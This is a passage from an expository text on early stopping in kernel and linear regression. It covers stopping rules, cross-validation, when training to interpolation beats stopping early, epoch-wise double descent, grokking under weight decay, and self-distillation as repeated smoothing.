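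If some of the kernel's eigenvalues are exactly zero and f* lies in its function space, the labels contain only noise along the corresponding eigendirections, so Averyanov and Celisse estimate σ² by averaging the squared label components there. For other kernels, they train for as long as is practical, weight the squared residual components by λ, and divide the total by the value it would have if σ² were 1 and no signal remained. Any remaining signal increases the estimate, so it tends to be too high, which makes the discrepancy principle stop too early. They proved that this bias disappears as the sample grows, if the run is long enough.

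Celisse and Wahl's guarantees assume that σ² is known. Raskutti and colleagues used an estimator whose ratio to the true variance converges to 1, which is enough because their rule tolerates some error in the variance.

### Generalised and leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids estimating σ². It trains on all but one example, records the squared error on the one left out, and averages over all n choices. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) approximates this with only one run. It divides the mean squared residual by (1 − d/n)², where d is the effective degrees of freedom.

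Patil and colleagues proved that GCV fails to converge to the true prediction error of early-stopped gradient descent at almost every training time. This happens even under the favourable conditions of a linear target, normal noise and independent standard normal features, with the number of features growing in proportion to n. Early stopping closely resembles ridge regression, but GCV estimates the prediction error of ridge regression consistently, even with many features.

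The filter factors explain why the problem becomes severe when there are more features than examples. For gradient flow, GCV equals

[(1/n) · Σᵢ bᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt)] / [(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−λᵢt)]²,

where bᵢ is the component of the labels along eigendirection i. After very long training, the smallest eigenvalue dominates both sums. The exponentials cancel, and the ratio approaches n times the squared label component along that single direction. Ridge leaves a fraction of each component proportional to 1/λ as its penalty goes to zero, so many directions keep contributing to both sums and the ratio remains reasonable.

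Patil and colleagues illustrated the result with 3,000 examples, a coefficient vector of norm 5 and a noise standard deviation of 1. With 6,000 features, GCV moved far from the true error as training continued, while leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout. The limiting value of GCV is in the thousands, whereas predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 26.

Patil and colleagues also proved that the leave-one-out error converges to the true prediction error at all steps simultaneously. In the limit, choosing the step with the lowest leave-one-out error is therefore as good as choosing by the true error. The theorem requires light-tailed features and noise, but the target need not be linear. Computing leave-one-out error by training n models takes a lot of computation, and they give a faster way to compute the same estimate.

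### A likelihood for the stopping time

Stopping at time t corresponds to a prior under which the labels' component along an eigendirection has variance proportional to exp(λt). Yao, Wang and colleagues use this correspondence in reverse, and choose the t that makes the observed labels most probable. Their method, restricted maximum likelihood, estimates the noise level at the same time, so it doesn't need σ² as an input. With λ̄ for the average eigenvalue, the chosen time solves

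Σᵢ (λᵢ − λ̄) · bᵢ² exp(−λᵢt) = 0.

The quantity bᵢ² exp(−λᵢt) is the remaining loss along direction i, including both the squared residual and the penalty implied by the stopping time. The equation holds at the time when these losses are uncorrelated with the eigenvalues. Before that time, the larger losses tend to lie in the leading directions, which still need fitting, and afterwards they tend to lie in the trailing ones.

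The equation has exactly one solution if the eigenvalues are not all equal and the initial losses are positively correlated with them. Without that correlation, the likelihood is highest at t = 0, so the rule results in no training.

Yao, Wang and colleagues proved that the prediction error at the chosen time, divided by the lowest error on the path, converges to 1. Their result requires the signal to be concentrated in directions with eigenvalues far above the average, and a fixed share of the eigenvalues to be far below it. Because the prediction error includes the noise in new labels, the ratio can be close to 1 even when the estimate is much further from f* than necessary. With σ² = 1, a squared distance from f* of 0.01 instead of 0.001 changes the ratio by less than 1 per cent. The guarantee is also of little use for small samples. For the first set of labels on the four-point path,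 the equation gives t = 7.6, although the second step of size 1 was best.

In the three neural network simulations mentioned earlier, the likelihood rule gave test errors of 0.138, 0.146 and 0.821, and validation on a third of the examples gave 0.139, 0.149 and 0.827. Training for 3.7 to 8.9 times as long as the likelihood rule chose would have minimised the test error, but the error had nearly levelled off by the rule's stopping time, so the improvement would have been small.

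The results were similar for the four clinical traits predicted from blood proteins. The likelihood rule's test error, as a fraction of each trait's variance, was 0.0009 to 0.0015 lower than with validation on 20 per cent of the data. The larger gain was in computing time, which fell from 8,400–10,100 seconds to 1,700–2,600 seconds. Validation had to evaluate the model repeatedly during 1,000 passes through the data, while the likelihood rule computed its stopping time from the kernel matrix at the start. For much larger samples, however, storing and decomposing that matrix requires a lot of memory and computing time.

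## When training to convergence beats stopping early

Every stopping rule described so far is meant to find a finite time at which the error on new inputs is lowest. In some problems no such time exists, because the error keeps falling until the model fits every label, including random ones. For one family of kernels, an exact formula gives the boundary between the two cases.

### An image experiment with random labels

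Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. It contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles that they labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of an automobile predicts its label, so a network can reproduce these labels only by memorising them. During training they measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles whose labels the network still got wrong.

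The networks had several designs, with roughly 1, 10 or 100 adjustable parameters per training image. In one design, only the last layer learned and the earlier layers kept their random initial values, so the network had a fixed kernel. For this network and a two-layer network, the error on new images of cats and dogs fell and then rose as the networks fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no such rise. Their test error was lowest after they had memorised every automobile, and it changed little in the rest of the 1,500 passes through the data.

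Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs, to check whether the result depended on putting all the random labels on a separate type of image. The larger deep networks again did best after memorising the random labels, although some designs then got visibly worse. The pattern also held with a different loss, with randomly cropped and flipped images, and with random labels on up to 80 per cent of the training set. Test error varied a great deal between these conditions, but in each it stayed close to its lowest value once training had reached it.

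These networks had classified every automobile as labelled but had not interpolated the labels. In the main experiment, the squared training error was still above zero and slowly falling after 1,500 passes. The experiment therefore does not show what happens at an exact fit, but this can be worked out with a kernel model.

### A kernel with a built-in ridge penalty

The inputs in the model are random points on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Each label is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a fixed plane through the centre the input lies, except that with probability ε the label is a coin flip instead. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced this set-up to study how one model can learn a rule and memorise exceptions. For the learner, the exceptions are ordinary label noise. Half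 of the coin flips agree with the rule by chance, so a fraction ε/2 of the labels are wrong.

When the kernel is a smooth function of the inner product, K(x, x′) = φ(x·x′/d), and n and d are large with a fixed ratio, the kernel matrix simplifies in three steps.

1. Two different random inputs are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so x·x′/d is close to zero. A straight line approximates φ well there, and the similarity is about φ(0) + φ′(0)·(x·x′/d).
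2. For an input paired with itself, x·x/d equals 1 and the similarity is φ(1). The straight line would give φ(0) + φ′(0). The difference, φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0), comes from the curved, higher-order part of φ and matters only on the diagonal of the matrix.
3. Writing C for the matrix of the values x·x′/d, the kernel matrix is therefore approximately

K ≈ φ′(0)·C + [φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0)]·I,

plus a constant term that has no effect on the errors in the limit.

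Ridge regression also adds a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, since its weights solve (K + nρI)c = y. Interpolating with the full kernel therefore gives the same weights as ridge regression with only the linear part. A new input doesn't coincide with any training point, so the diagonal term adds nothing to its prediction. The interpolating function behaves like a linear ridge fit almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point to match the label.

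The strength of this built-in ridge, relative to the linear part, is

κ = [φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0)]/φ′(0).

For a Gaussian kernel exp(−h(1 − x·x′/d)), this equals (eʰ − 1 − h)/h, which is 0.72 for h = 1 and 2.19 for h = 2. Narrower kernels (larger h) have a stronger built-in ridge.

### The critical balance

Take an eigendirection of C with eigenvalue v. At a new input, the prediction from gradient flow contains the fraction

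[v/(v + κ)] · [1 − exp(−τ(v + κ))]

of the rule's component, where τ = φ′(0)t/n is the training time in rescaled units. The second bracket is the usual filter factor. The first is the ridge filter, and it remains in place after the filter factor has reached 1.

The best fraction is the signal's share of the labels' component, as it was for ordinary regression. A linear function can explain a share (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the variance of the labels. The factor 2/π appears because the labels record only the sign of a linear function, and everything left over counts as noise. The best fraction is then v/(v + κ*), with

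κ* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This ratio of noise to signal is 0.57 when none of the labels are random, 1.45 when 20 per cent are, and 5.28 when half are. If κ = κ*, the interpolating fit's filter is exactly the best one.

A classifier uses only the sign of its prediction, so its error depends on the relative sizes of the components and would not change if all of them were halved. Suppose two directions have v = 2 and v = 0.2, and 20 per cent of the labels are random. The next table shows the fraction fitted in the trailing direction divided by the fraction fitted in the leading one.

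| Built-in ridge κ | Ratio at the start | Ratio at convergence | Best ratio | Best time τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Convergence |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | Convergence |

Training always raises the ratio, because the leading direction is learned first and the trailing one catches up. With a weak built-in ridge, the ratio passes its best value, and training should stop there. With a strong ridge, the ratio stays below its best value even at convergence, so further training always helps, but the final classifier is still worse than it would be with a better kernel. At κ = κ*, the ratio reaches its best value exactly at convergence.

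Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that the same three regimes exist for the full range of eigenvalues. They express the balance as an angle γ, where tan²γ = 1/κ, and the critical angle corresponds to κ = κ*. The critical angle is about 46 degrees with 10 per cent random labels and 40 degrees with 20 per cent. Early stopping helps exactly when a kernel's angle is above the critical angle.

The proof concerns the directions that training fits last, which have the smallest v. When κ is below κ*, the converged fit shrinks these directions too little. They contribute more noise relative to signal than the other directions, so the last stage of training makes the classifier worse. When κ is at least κ*, they contribute no more noise relative to signal than the others, and the error falls until the end of training.

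At the critical angle, the interpolating fit has a lower error than the fit from any other kernel in the family, whatever the stopping time. When there are two directions, a kernel with a weak built-in ridge can reach the best ratio if training stops at the right time, but no finite stopping time gives the best ratio for every pair of directions when the eigenvalues span a continuous range. An explicit ridge penalty can do so by raising κ to κ*, but the fit then no longer interpolates.

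In simulations with the full Gaussian kernel, in 1,000 or 4,000 dimensions, the errors closely followed the predictions. On 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, again with randomly labelled automobiles, test error clearly rose late in training for some widths of the Gaussian kernel and rose little or not at all for others. A width without a late rise did not necessarily have the lowest error, which agrees with the theory's prediction for kernels whose built-in ridge is too strong.

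The boundary does not move when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the variances stay bounded and the target is not aligned with particular directions. If the target is aligned, the boundary can move. This matters because early stopping had its largest advantage over ridge when the target lay in the leading direction.

### Sample size and the size of the gain

κ* depends on the fraction of random labels but not on the number of examples. To correct for noise, a linear fit must add the noise-to-signal ratio to the diagonal of C, and this ratio doesn't depend on sample size. The amount the kernel adds depends only on the shape of φ. More examples change the eigenvalues v, and therefore the test error and the best stopping time, but not which of κ and κ* is larger.

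In the notation of the earlier sections, the optimal penalty ρ = σ²/(nθ²) shrinks as n grows. The built-in penalty shrinks at the same rate on that scale, because dividing K by n also divides its diagonal by n.

Sample size affects how much early stopping helps. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated the gain for a kernel at an angle of 36 degrees (κ = 1.89). Stopping early helps this kernel only when more than 26 per cent of the labels are random. Even then it lowers the test error only slightly, and the contours on their map of the gain run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

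The gain from stopping early can be much larger for nearly linear kernels. With κ = 0.01, 20 per cent random labels and as many examples as dimensions, the paper's formulas give a test error of about 39 per cent at convergence and 31 per cent at the best stopping time. Accidental small eigenvalues do the most harm in this setting, and the built-in ridge is too weak to suppress their effect.

### Why each direction can still have a finite best time

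When labels are noisy, every eigendirection has a finite stopping time that minimizes squared estimation error. The same holds in the new model for predictions at the training inputs, where the best filter factor is v/(v + κ*). This is below 1, while a converged fit has a factor of 1 and so reproduces all the noise.

At new inputs, the built-in ridge has already multiplied the prediction by v/(v + κ). The filter factor that brings the product to its best value is therefore

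(v + κ)/(v + κ*).

This equals 1 when κ = κ* and exceeds 1 when κ is larger. Gradient flow can't raise a filter factor above 1, so in both cases it does best by training to convergence. The two kinds of input differ because of the spikes, which reproduce the noise at the training points and make the fit wrong there, but new inputs almost never fall on them.

If κ is below κ*, setting the filter factor equal to this value gives the best time,

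τ = ln[(v + κ*)/(κ* − κ)]/(v + κ).

With κ* = 1.45 and v = 1, the best stopping time is 0.52 for κ = 0, 0.84 for κ = 1 and 1.6 for κ = 1.4. It goes to infinity as κ approaches κ*, whatever the value of v, so the squared error at new inputs has the same boundary as the classification error.

### Explicit penalties and shrinking steps

An explicit ridge penalty moves the best time in the same way. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* derives a formula for it in ordinary linear regression, which for small steps is

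t = ln[(nλθ² + σ²)/(σ² − nρθ²)]/(λ + ρ),

where θ² is the average squared coefficient. Without a penalty, this is the earlier formula for the best time along one direction. As ρ rises to σ²/(nθ²), the best time goes to infinity in every direction, which accounts for the penalty threshold described earlier.

In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 features, this threshold was 0.306. With penalties of 0 and 0.061, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early helped, but with penalties of 0.306 and 0.49 the error fell throughout training. The same pattern appeared when the inputs were 1,000 real images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with artificial labels from a random linear rule.

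The paper also proves that, for any set of features, some finite stopping time beats convergence when there is no penalty, the labels are noisy and the total training time is unlimited. This theorem averages over true coefficients that favour no feature, so it doesn't contradict the result for kernels, which also have features and no explicit penalty. In the kernel model, the rule lies entirely in the linear features. Errors in different sample eigendirections then interact at new inputs, and the average that would cancel those interactions doesn't apply.

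The condition on total training time excludes step sizes that shrink quickly. If the k-th step is 1/k², the steps add up to only about 1.64, however long the run. The fit may then never reach the time at which its error is lowest, in which case there is no reason to stop early. Constant steps and steps proportional to 1/k add up without limit, so they eventually pass that time. With handwritten digits and no penalty, early stopping helped under most of the six step-size schedules tested. The exception was a schedule whose steps shrank exponentially.

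### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training label, including the noise, and still predicts new data well. For example, the spikes in the kernel model fit the noise at the training points but leave the function almost unchanged elsewhere.

As Farné and colleagues point out, a kernel that performs well at interpolation may still have a lower test error with a positive ridge penalty. In their model, every nonlinear kernel can fit all the labels, and many reach the lowest possible error with a well-chosen ridge penalty. Far fewer reach that error while fitting every random label, because their built-in ridge must then be right without an added penalty.

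Using benign overfitting as an argument against early stopping requires comparing the interpolating model with earlier points in the same run. An interpolating model with a test error of 12 per cent may look satisfactory, but an earlier point in the run may have had a lower error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová make this comparison over the whole run and find that interpolation is better only when κ is at least κ*.

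### Keeping the optimal rate up to interpolation

Lu and colleagues ask the weaker question of whether continuing to interpolation worsens the error rate once training has already reached the best possible rate. Their inputs again lie on a sphere and their kernel depends on the inner product, but the sample size n can grow as any power of the dimension d.

The eigenvalues of such a kernel fall into blocks. About d directions correspond to linear functions and have eigenvalues of order 1/d, about d² directions correspond to quadratic functions and have eigenvalues of order 1/d², and so on. Suppose the number of examples n grows as d^1.5, as with 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The sample is then large enough to learn the linear block but not the quadratic one. Interpolation fits the whole linear block, and fitting the noise there adds an error of order d/n, which is 0.1 in this example.

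Whether this cost matters depends on the alignment s. The signal in the linear block is of order d^(−s).

- If s = 1, the signal is of order 0.01. Leaving the linear block out loses only that much, so a well-stopped run has an error of order 0.01 and interpolation is ten times worse.
- If s = 0.5, the signal is of order 0.1, the same as the noise. Fitting the block neither helps nor hurts the rate, and the error stays of order 0.1 from the best stopping time to interpolation.

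Lu and colleagues prove a sharp threshold of this kind. When n grows as d^1.5, the error keeps the optimal rate until interpolation if s is positive and at most 0.5. For larger s, the error becomes worse by a power of d before then. The threshold is 0.1 when n grows as d^0.9 and zero when n grows as d², and s has no upper limit when n grows no faster than √d.

The error can shrink at the same rate with or without regularisation and still shrink slowly. When n grows as d^0.9 and s = 0.05, the error is of order d^(−0.05) at every level of regularisation considered, including none. In 1,000 dimensions, with about 500 examples, that factor is 0.71. Training longer does little harm here because no stopping time gives an accurate fit.

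The theorem also holds only up to constant factors, so the error could double between the best stopping time and interpolation without changing the rate. It can't be used to detect gains as small as the fractions of a percentage point in the classification example. When the dimension is fixed instead of growing, interpolating noisy labels can fail to recover f* even with unlimited data.

### Error that falls, rises and falls again

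The error can fall, rise and fall again during training when a model learns some features much faster than others. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the data). It is named after a similar curve that appears as a model gains parameters, but the two have different causes.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* illustrates the effect with two independent features. One has a standard deviation of 1 and a true coefficient of 1.5, and the other has a standard deviation of 0.15 and a coefficient of 10. They are equally useful for prediction, but with a step size of 0.05 the model learns the first about 44 times faster. With a noise level of σ²/n = 2, chosen here to make the effect easy to see, the paper's formula gives these prediction errors.

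| Step | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Convergence | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 80 the model has fitted most of the noise in the fast feature but has learned little of the slow one, so the total error is high. The error then falls for hundreds of steps as the model fits the slow feature. A hold-out rule that stops at the first rise in error would end training near step 16 and miss the lower error at step 670. If the slow feature's coefficient is 15 instead of 10, the error at the first minimum is about 5.9, and even the fully converged fit has a lower error of 4.00.

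Using a larger step size for the slow feature, a form of preconditioning, removes the double descent. In the first example, a step size of 2.2 for that feature makes the two error curves identical, and the total error falls to 2.12 after about 15 steps. This works well here because both features have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so there is no benefit to learning one before the other. If the slow feature were mostly noise, speeding it up would make early stopping worse.

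The paper found a similar pattern in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random labels. The convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer. Changing the layers' step sizes removed the second descent and lowered the error at the best stopping time. The variance of the network's predictions rose throughout training, whereas in double descent over model size it typically rises and then falls, so the same explanation can't account for both curves. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites further analyses of linear models that attribute the effect to differences in learning speed.

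Other experiments with networks support parts of this account. *Forget Me Not* (2025) found that most of the training examples a network memorises during the second improvement have correct labels. This fits the idea that the network is still learning useful but slow patterns at that stage. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise removed the double descent. However, that paper attributes the rise in error to the network's internal features deteriorating, which can't happen with a fixed kernel.

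Label noise may not be the only trigger of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained networks to sort simulated collisions into four classes. Double descent appeared with 7 million events in their natural, unequal proportions, but not with 800,000 events divided equally among the classes. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. But the unbalanced training set was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imbalance.

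## When running longer removes components

In most of the cases so far, the fit began at zero, so a longer run could only add components. A model that begins with random weights already contains components unrelated to the data, and training has to remove them.

### One equation for the start and the target

Let θ be the model's coefficient along one eigendirection. It begins at θ₀, and θ* is the value that would fit the labels exactly, noise included. Suppose training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every coefficient at a rate w times its current size. Weight decay is the gradient of a ridge penalty, so w has the same role as ρ in the earlier formulas. Gradient flow then follows

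dθ/dt = λ(θ* − θ) − wθ.

The coefficient stops changing when it reaches λθ*/(λ + w), and its distance from that value decays at the rate λ + w. The solution is

θ(t) = θ₀ exp(−(λ + w)t) + (λθ*/(λ + w))(1 − exp(−(λ + w)t)).

As training continues, one filter removes the components of the starting point θ₀, while another admits the components of θ*, which come from the data. Along a given direction, both filters act at the same speed.

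The next table uses w = 0.001. The middle columns give the fraction of the starting coefficient that remains, and the last column gives the fraction of the target that the fit eventually contains.

| Eigenvalue λ | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 5,000 | Target fitted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.990 |
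| 0.01 | 0.896 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0 |

Stopping early therefore gives a smooth fit only if the start is smooth or close to zero. At t = 10, the fit still contains 90 per cent of the random start's component along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

A random start also delays the best stopping time. Without weight decay, the squared bias along one direction is (θ − θ₀)² exp(−2λt), where θ is now the true coefficient. If the starting coefficients have mean zero and variance ν², the average of (θ − θ₀)² is θ² + ν², and the best time becomes

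t = (1/λ) ln(1 + nλ(θ² + ν²)/σ²).

Suppose a direction has no signal and eigenvalue λ = 0.01, with 100 examples and noise variance σ² = 1. If its coefficient starts at zero, the best stopping time is zero. If the coefficient starts at a random value with variance ν² = 1, the best stopping time is 69, because training first has to remove that initial value.

### Directions with eigenvalue zero

A linear model with more features than examples has directions along which the training inputs do not vary. Their eigenvalue is zero, so the equation reduces to θ₀ exp(−wt), and only weight decay removes the starting component. This component affects predictions at new inputs but not the training error.

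*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, which any weights that add up to 2 fit. The eigendirection (1, 1) has eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue zero. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly raises both weights by about 1, to (0, 2). Weight decay then slowly removes the difference between the weights, and the model ends near (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. The training loss was very low after about ten steps, but the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall that far. With less weight decay, the final loss was lower, but the test loss took longer to fall.

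The long run helps here because the true rule is x₁ + x₂. If the rule had been 2x₂, which gives the same label for the one training example, the weights (0, 2) would have been right, and weight decay would have moved the model from them to (1, 1). For independent inputs with variance 1, the squared test error would have risen from 0 to 2. Removing the initial weights' component along directions that the data don't cover improves prediction only if the true coefficients along those directions are small.

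### Weight decay and grokking

In grokking, a model fits its training examples early but predicts new ones badly for a long time before improving. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) traces the name to a 2022 experiment by Power and colleagues, who trained a small transformer with weight decay on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock).

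Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the whole sequence can occur in linear regression. Their theorem requires noiseless labels from a linear rule, enough examples, many more features than examples, random initial weights and a small weight decay w. The component of the weights along the directions the data cover converges quickly. The rest shrinks slowly, by a factor of 1 − ηw per step at learning rate η, so the wait for good predictions grows in proportion to 1/w. Larger initial weights also lengthen the wait, but only logarithmically.

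In their standard experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, starting coefficients with variance 1, a step size of 1 and w = 0.0001. Their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. According to the one-direction equation, the test error falls below 0.01 after about 23,000 steps. The measured times changed with the settings as the theory predicts.

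Almost all of the late improvement in this experiment comes from removing the random initial weights. The true coefficients have a total squared size of 1 and each feature has a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that predicts zero everywhere has a test error of 0.001, already well below the threshold of 0.01. Starting from zero without weight decay would also avoid the delay. Xu and colleagues point out that such a run converges to the same solution as one from a random start with very small weight decay.

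The equation gives a smooth exponential decline in test error, whereas published grokking curves often show a plateau and then a sudden jump. The difference is partly due to how performance is measured. When Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold, the plateau appeared in linear regression too.

For nonlinear models, Boursier and colleagues proved a similar two-stage result in the limit where the weight decay w goes to zero. The weights first move as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of minima of the training loss. At times of order 1/w, they start to drift along that set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Musat proved closely related results and tested them on small networks that learned modular addition. The updates aligned most closely with the predicted direction during the late improvement.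 *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) describes the same drift as movement along directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

None of this guarantees better predictions, as Boursier and colleagues say of their own theorem. A smaller norm helps only if it suits the target, and the type of norm also matters. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied linear rules with few non-zero coefficients. For noiseless labels and far more features than examples, they constructed a family of penalties under which the training error always tends to zero. As the penalty changes, the test error jumps from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero.

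They also compared penalties between the sum of squared coefficients and the sum of absolute values, and found that the improvement just before exact fitting was larger for penalties closer to the sum of absolute values and for targets with fewer non-zero coefficients. These theorems vary the strength of the penalty instead of the training time, but experiments with simple networks gave the same ordering. In the one-direction equation, weight decay penalises squares, so it can remove the initial value from a direction with eigenvalue zero but can never recover the target's component there. A penalty that favours few non-zero coefficients can sometimes recover it.

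Researchers disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. Boursier and colleagues accept that it can occur without weight decay in classification but, to their knowledge, not in regression. That seems too strong, because Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Levi and colleagues (2024) of grokking in linear regression without weight decay, with about as many features as examples. Such samples have very small non-zero eigenvalues λ, and along those directions the contribution of the starting weights decays slowly, at rate λ, even when w = 0. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gromov in which two-layer networks grokked modular arithmetic without any regularisation. Gromov attributed this to the networks learning new features, which a model with a fixed kernel can't do.

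The proofs do not yet cover noisy labels. The equation shows one difficulty. If w is much smaller than every non-zero eigenvalue, a long run removes the effect of the starting point but also fits nearly all the noise. A larger w suppresses more of the noise and removes the effect of the starting point sooner, but it also shrinks the signal.

### Refitting residuals and smoothing again

Even without a random start, one way of using a smoother repeatedly admits components and another removes them. A smoother is a matrix S that turns labels into smoothed fitted values, for example by averaging each value with its neighbours or by solving a ridge problem. Suppose S is symmetric and multiplies the labels' component along some eigendirection by a factor s between 0 and 1.

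One procedure starts from f₀ = 0 and repeatedly smooths the residuals, adding the result to the fit:

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ + S(y − fₖ).

After k rounds the fit contains the fraction 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ of the component. The other procedure starts from the labels themselves, f₀ = y, and smooths its own output:

fₖ₊₁ = S fₖ.

The fraction is then sᵏ. The procedures agree after one round and differ greatly after ten.

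| s | Either procedure, 1 round | Refitting residuals, 10 rounds | Smoothing again, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Boosting with squared error and gradient descent both fit the residuals at each step; for gradient descent, the smoother is S = ηK/n. Repeatedly blurring an image instead smooths the previous output, so fine grain disappears first, then edges, and eventually most of the picture. Repeated averaging over a graph does the same to the values on its vertices.

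The four-point path shows when each procedure helps. Let S be half the similarity matrix, so each new value is a weighted average of the old ones. Then s is 1 for the constant, 0.85 for the slope, 0.5 for the valley and 0.15 for the zigzag. As in the stopping-rule example, f* has components 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the noisy labels have components 5, 3, 1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error from f*.

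| Rounds | Refitting residuals | Smoothing again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.25 |

One round of this smoother leaves too much noise in the fit, so smoothing again helps and refitting the residuals hurts. A smoother that removes too much signal in one round would need its residuals refitted instead. As in the two experiments with beads, after enough rounds refitting reproduces the labels, while repeated smoothing keeps only the constant pattern.

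### Self-distillation

In knowledge distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). In self-distillation, both models have the same design and training inputs. This adds no new information about the task, yet researchers have often found that the student predicts better than its teacher.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained the improvement for kernel ridge regression. If each new fit uses the previous predictions as its labels, it multiplies every component by the ridge factor again. With a constant penalty, k fits leave the fraction

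[λ/(λ + ρ)]ᵏ,

so self-distillation is repeated smoothing with a ridge fit as the smoother. Refitting the residuals with the same smoother would instead give iterated Tikhonov regularisation.

The repeated fits narrow the set of directions more than a single fit can. For one ridge fit, or one run of gradient flow from zero, the ratio between two filter factors never exceeds the ratio between their eigenvalues. With ρ = 0.1 and eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, whose ratio is 100, the leading ridge factor is 10 times the trailing one after one fit and 10,000 times after four.

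A few rounds can therefore compensate for a penalty that is too weak. In the earlier regression example with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, true coefficients 1, 1 and 0.1, 100 examples and σ² = 1, a single fit with ρ = 0.01 has an estimation risk of 0.353. The risk falls to 0.177 after two fits and 0.152 after three, lower than the best single ridge fit's risk of 0.188. It then rises to 0.171 after four fits and 0.420 after ten, because the fit has lost too much of the middle component.

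Mobahi and colleagues reset the penalty in each round so that the mean squared difference between the predictions and the latest labels equalled a fixed tolerance. The labels shrink from round to round, and once their mean square falls below the tolerance, the zero function is an acceptable fit and the solution collapses to it.

In one example, self-distillation was applied to 11 noisy points from a sine wave, with a penalty on curvature. It first improved the curve and then flattened it, and the solution collapsed after four fits. The general lower bound on the number of rounds before collapse is loose. It divides by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, and in this example it guarantees less than one round if that ratio is above about 3.

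They also ran chains of more than ten rounds, ten times each, with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with successive rounds, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. The same pattern appeared with the cross-entropy loss, which the theory doesn't cover. To compare self-distillation with early stopping, they trained a new network for each distilled model and stopped when it reached the same training loss. The test accuracies differed, so the two procedures did not regularise these networks in the same way.

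The kernel model doesn't account for how the loss on the original training labels changed in the networks, where it fell during the first rounds before it rose. In the kernel model, every round shrinks every component further, so this loss can only rise. Replacing the teacher's predictions with its most likely class also improved the students, a result that Mobahi and colleagues found surprising and did not explain.

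### Mixing the original labels back in

The eventual decline occurs when each student sees only its teacher's predictions. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied students that train on a mixture, with weight ξ on the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ on the original labels. If s is the ridge factor, the student's filter factor is

(1 − ξ)s + ξs².

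Changing the weight ξ moves the student between a filter that removes components and one that admits them. With ξ = 1 the student's filter is s², the result of smoothing again. With ξ = 0 it is the ordinary ridge fit. With ξ = −1 it is 2s − s² = 1 − (1 − s)², which is what two rounds of residual refitting give.

With the best weights, an extra round can't raise the expected error at the training inputs, because the weights can always be set to reproduce the earlier fit. Pareek and colleagues proved that if the data matrix has r distinct non-zero singular values, r rounds are enough to give every direction its best filter factor. When the target lies along one eigendirection, the error can be lower than the best ridge fit's by a factor of order r. When the target is spread equally over the directions, or all the eigenvalues are equal, ridge is already optimal, so extra rounds can't reduce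 the error.

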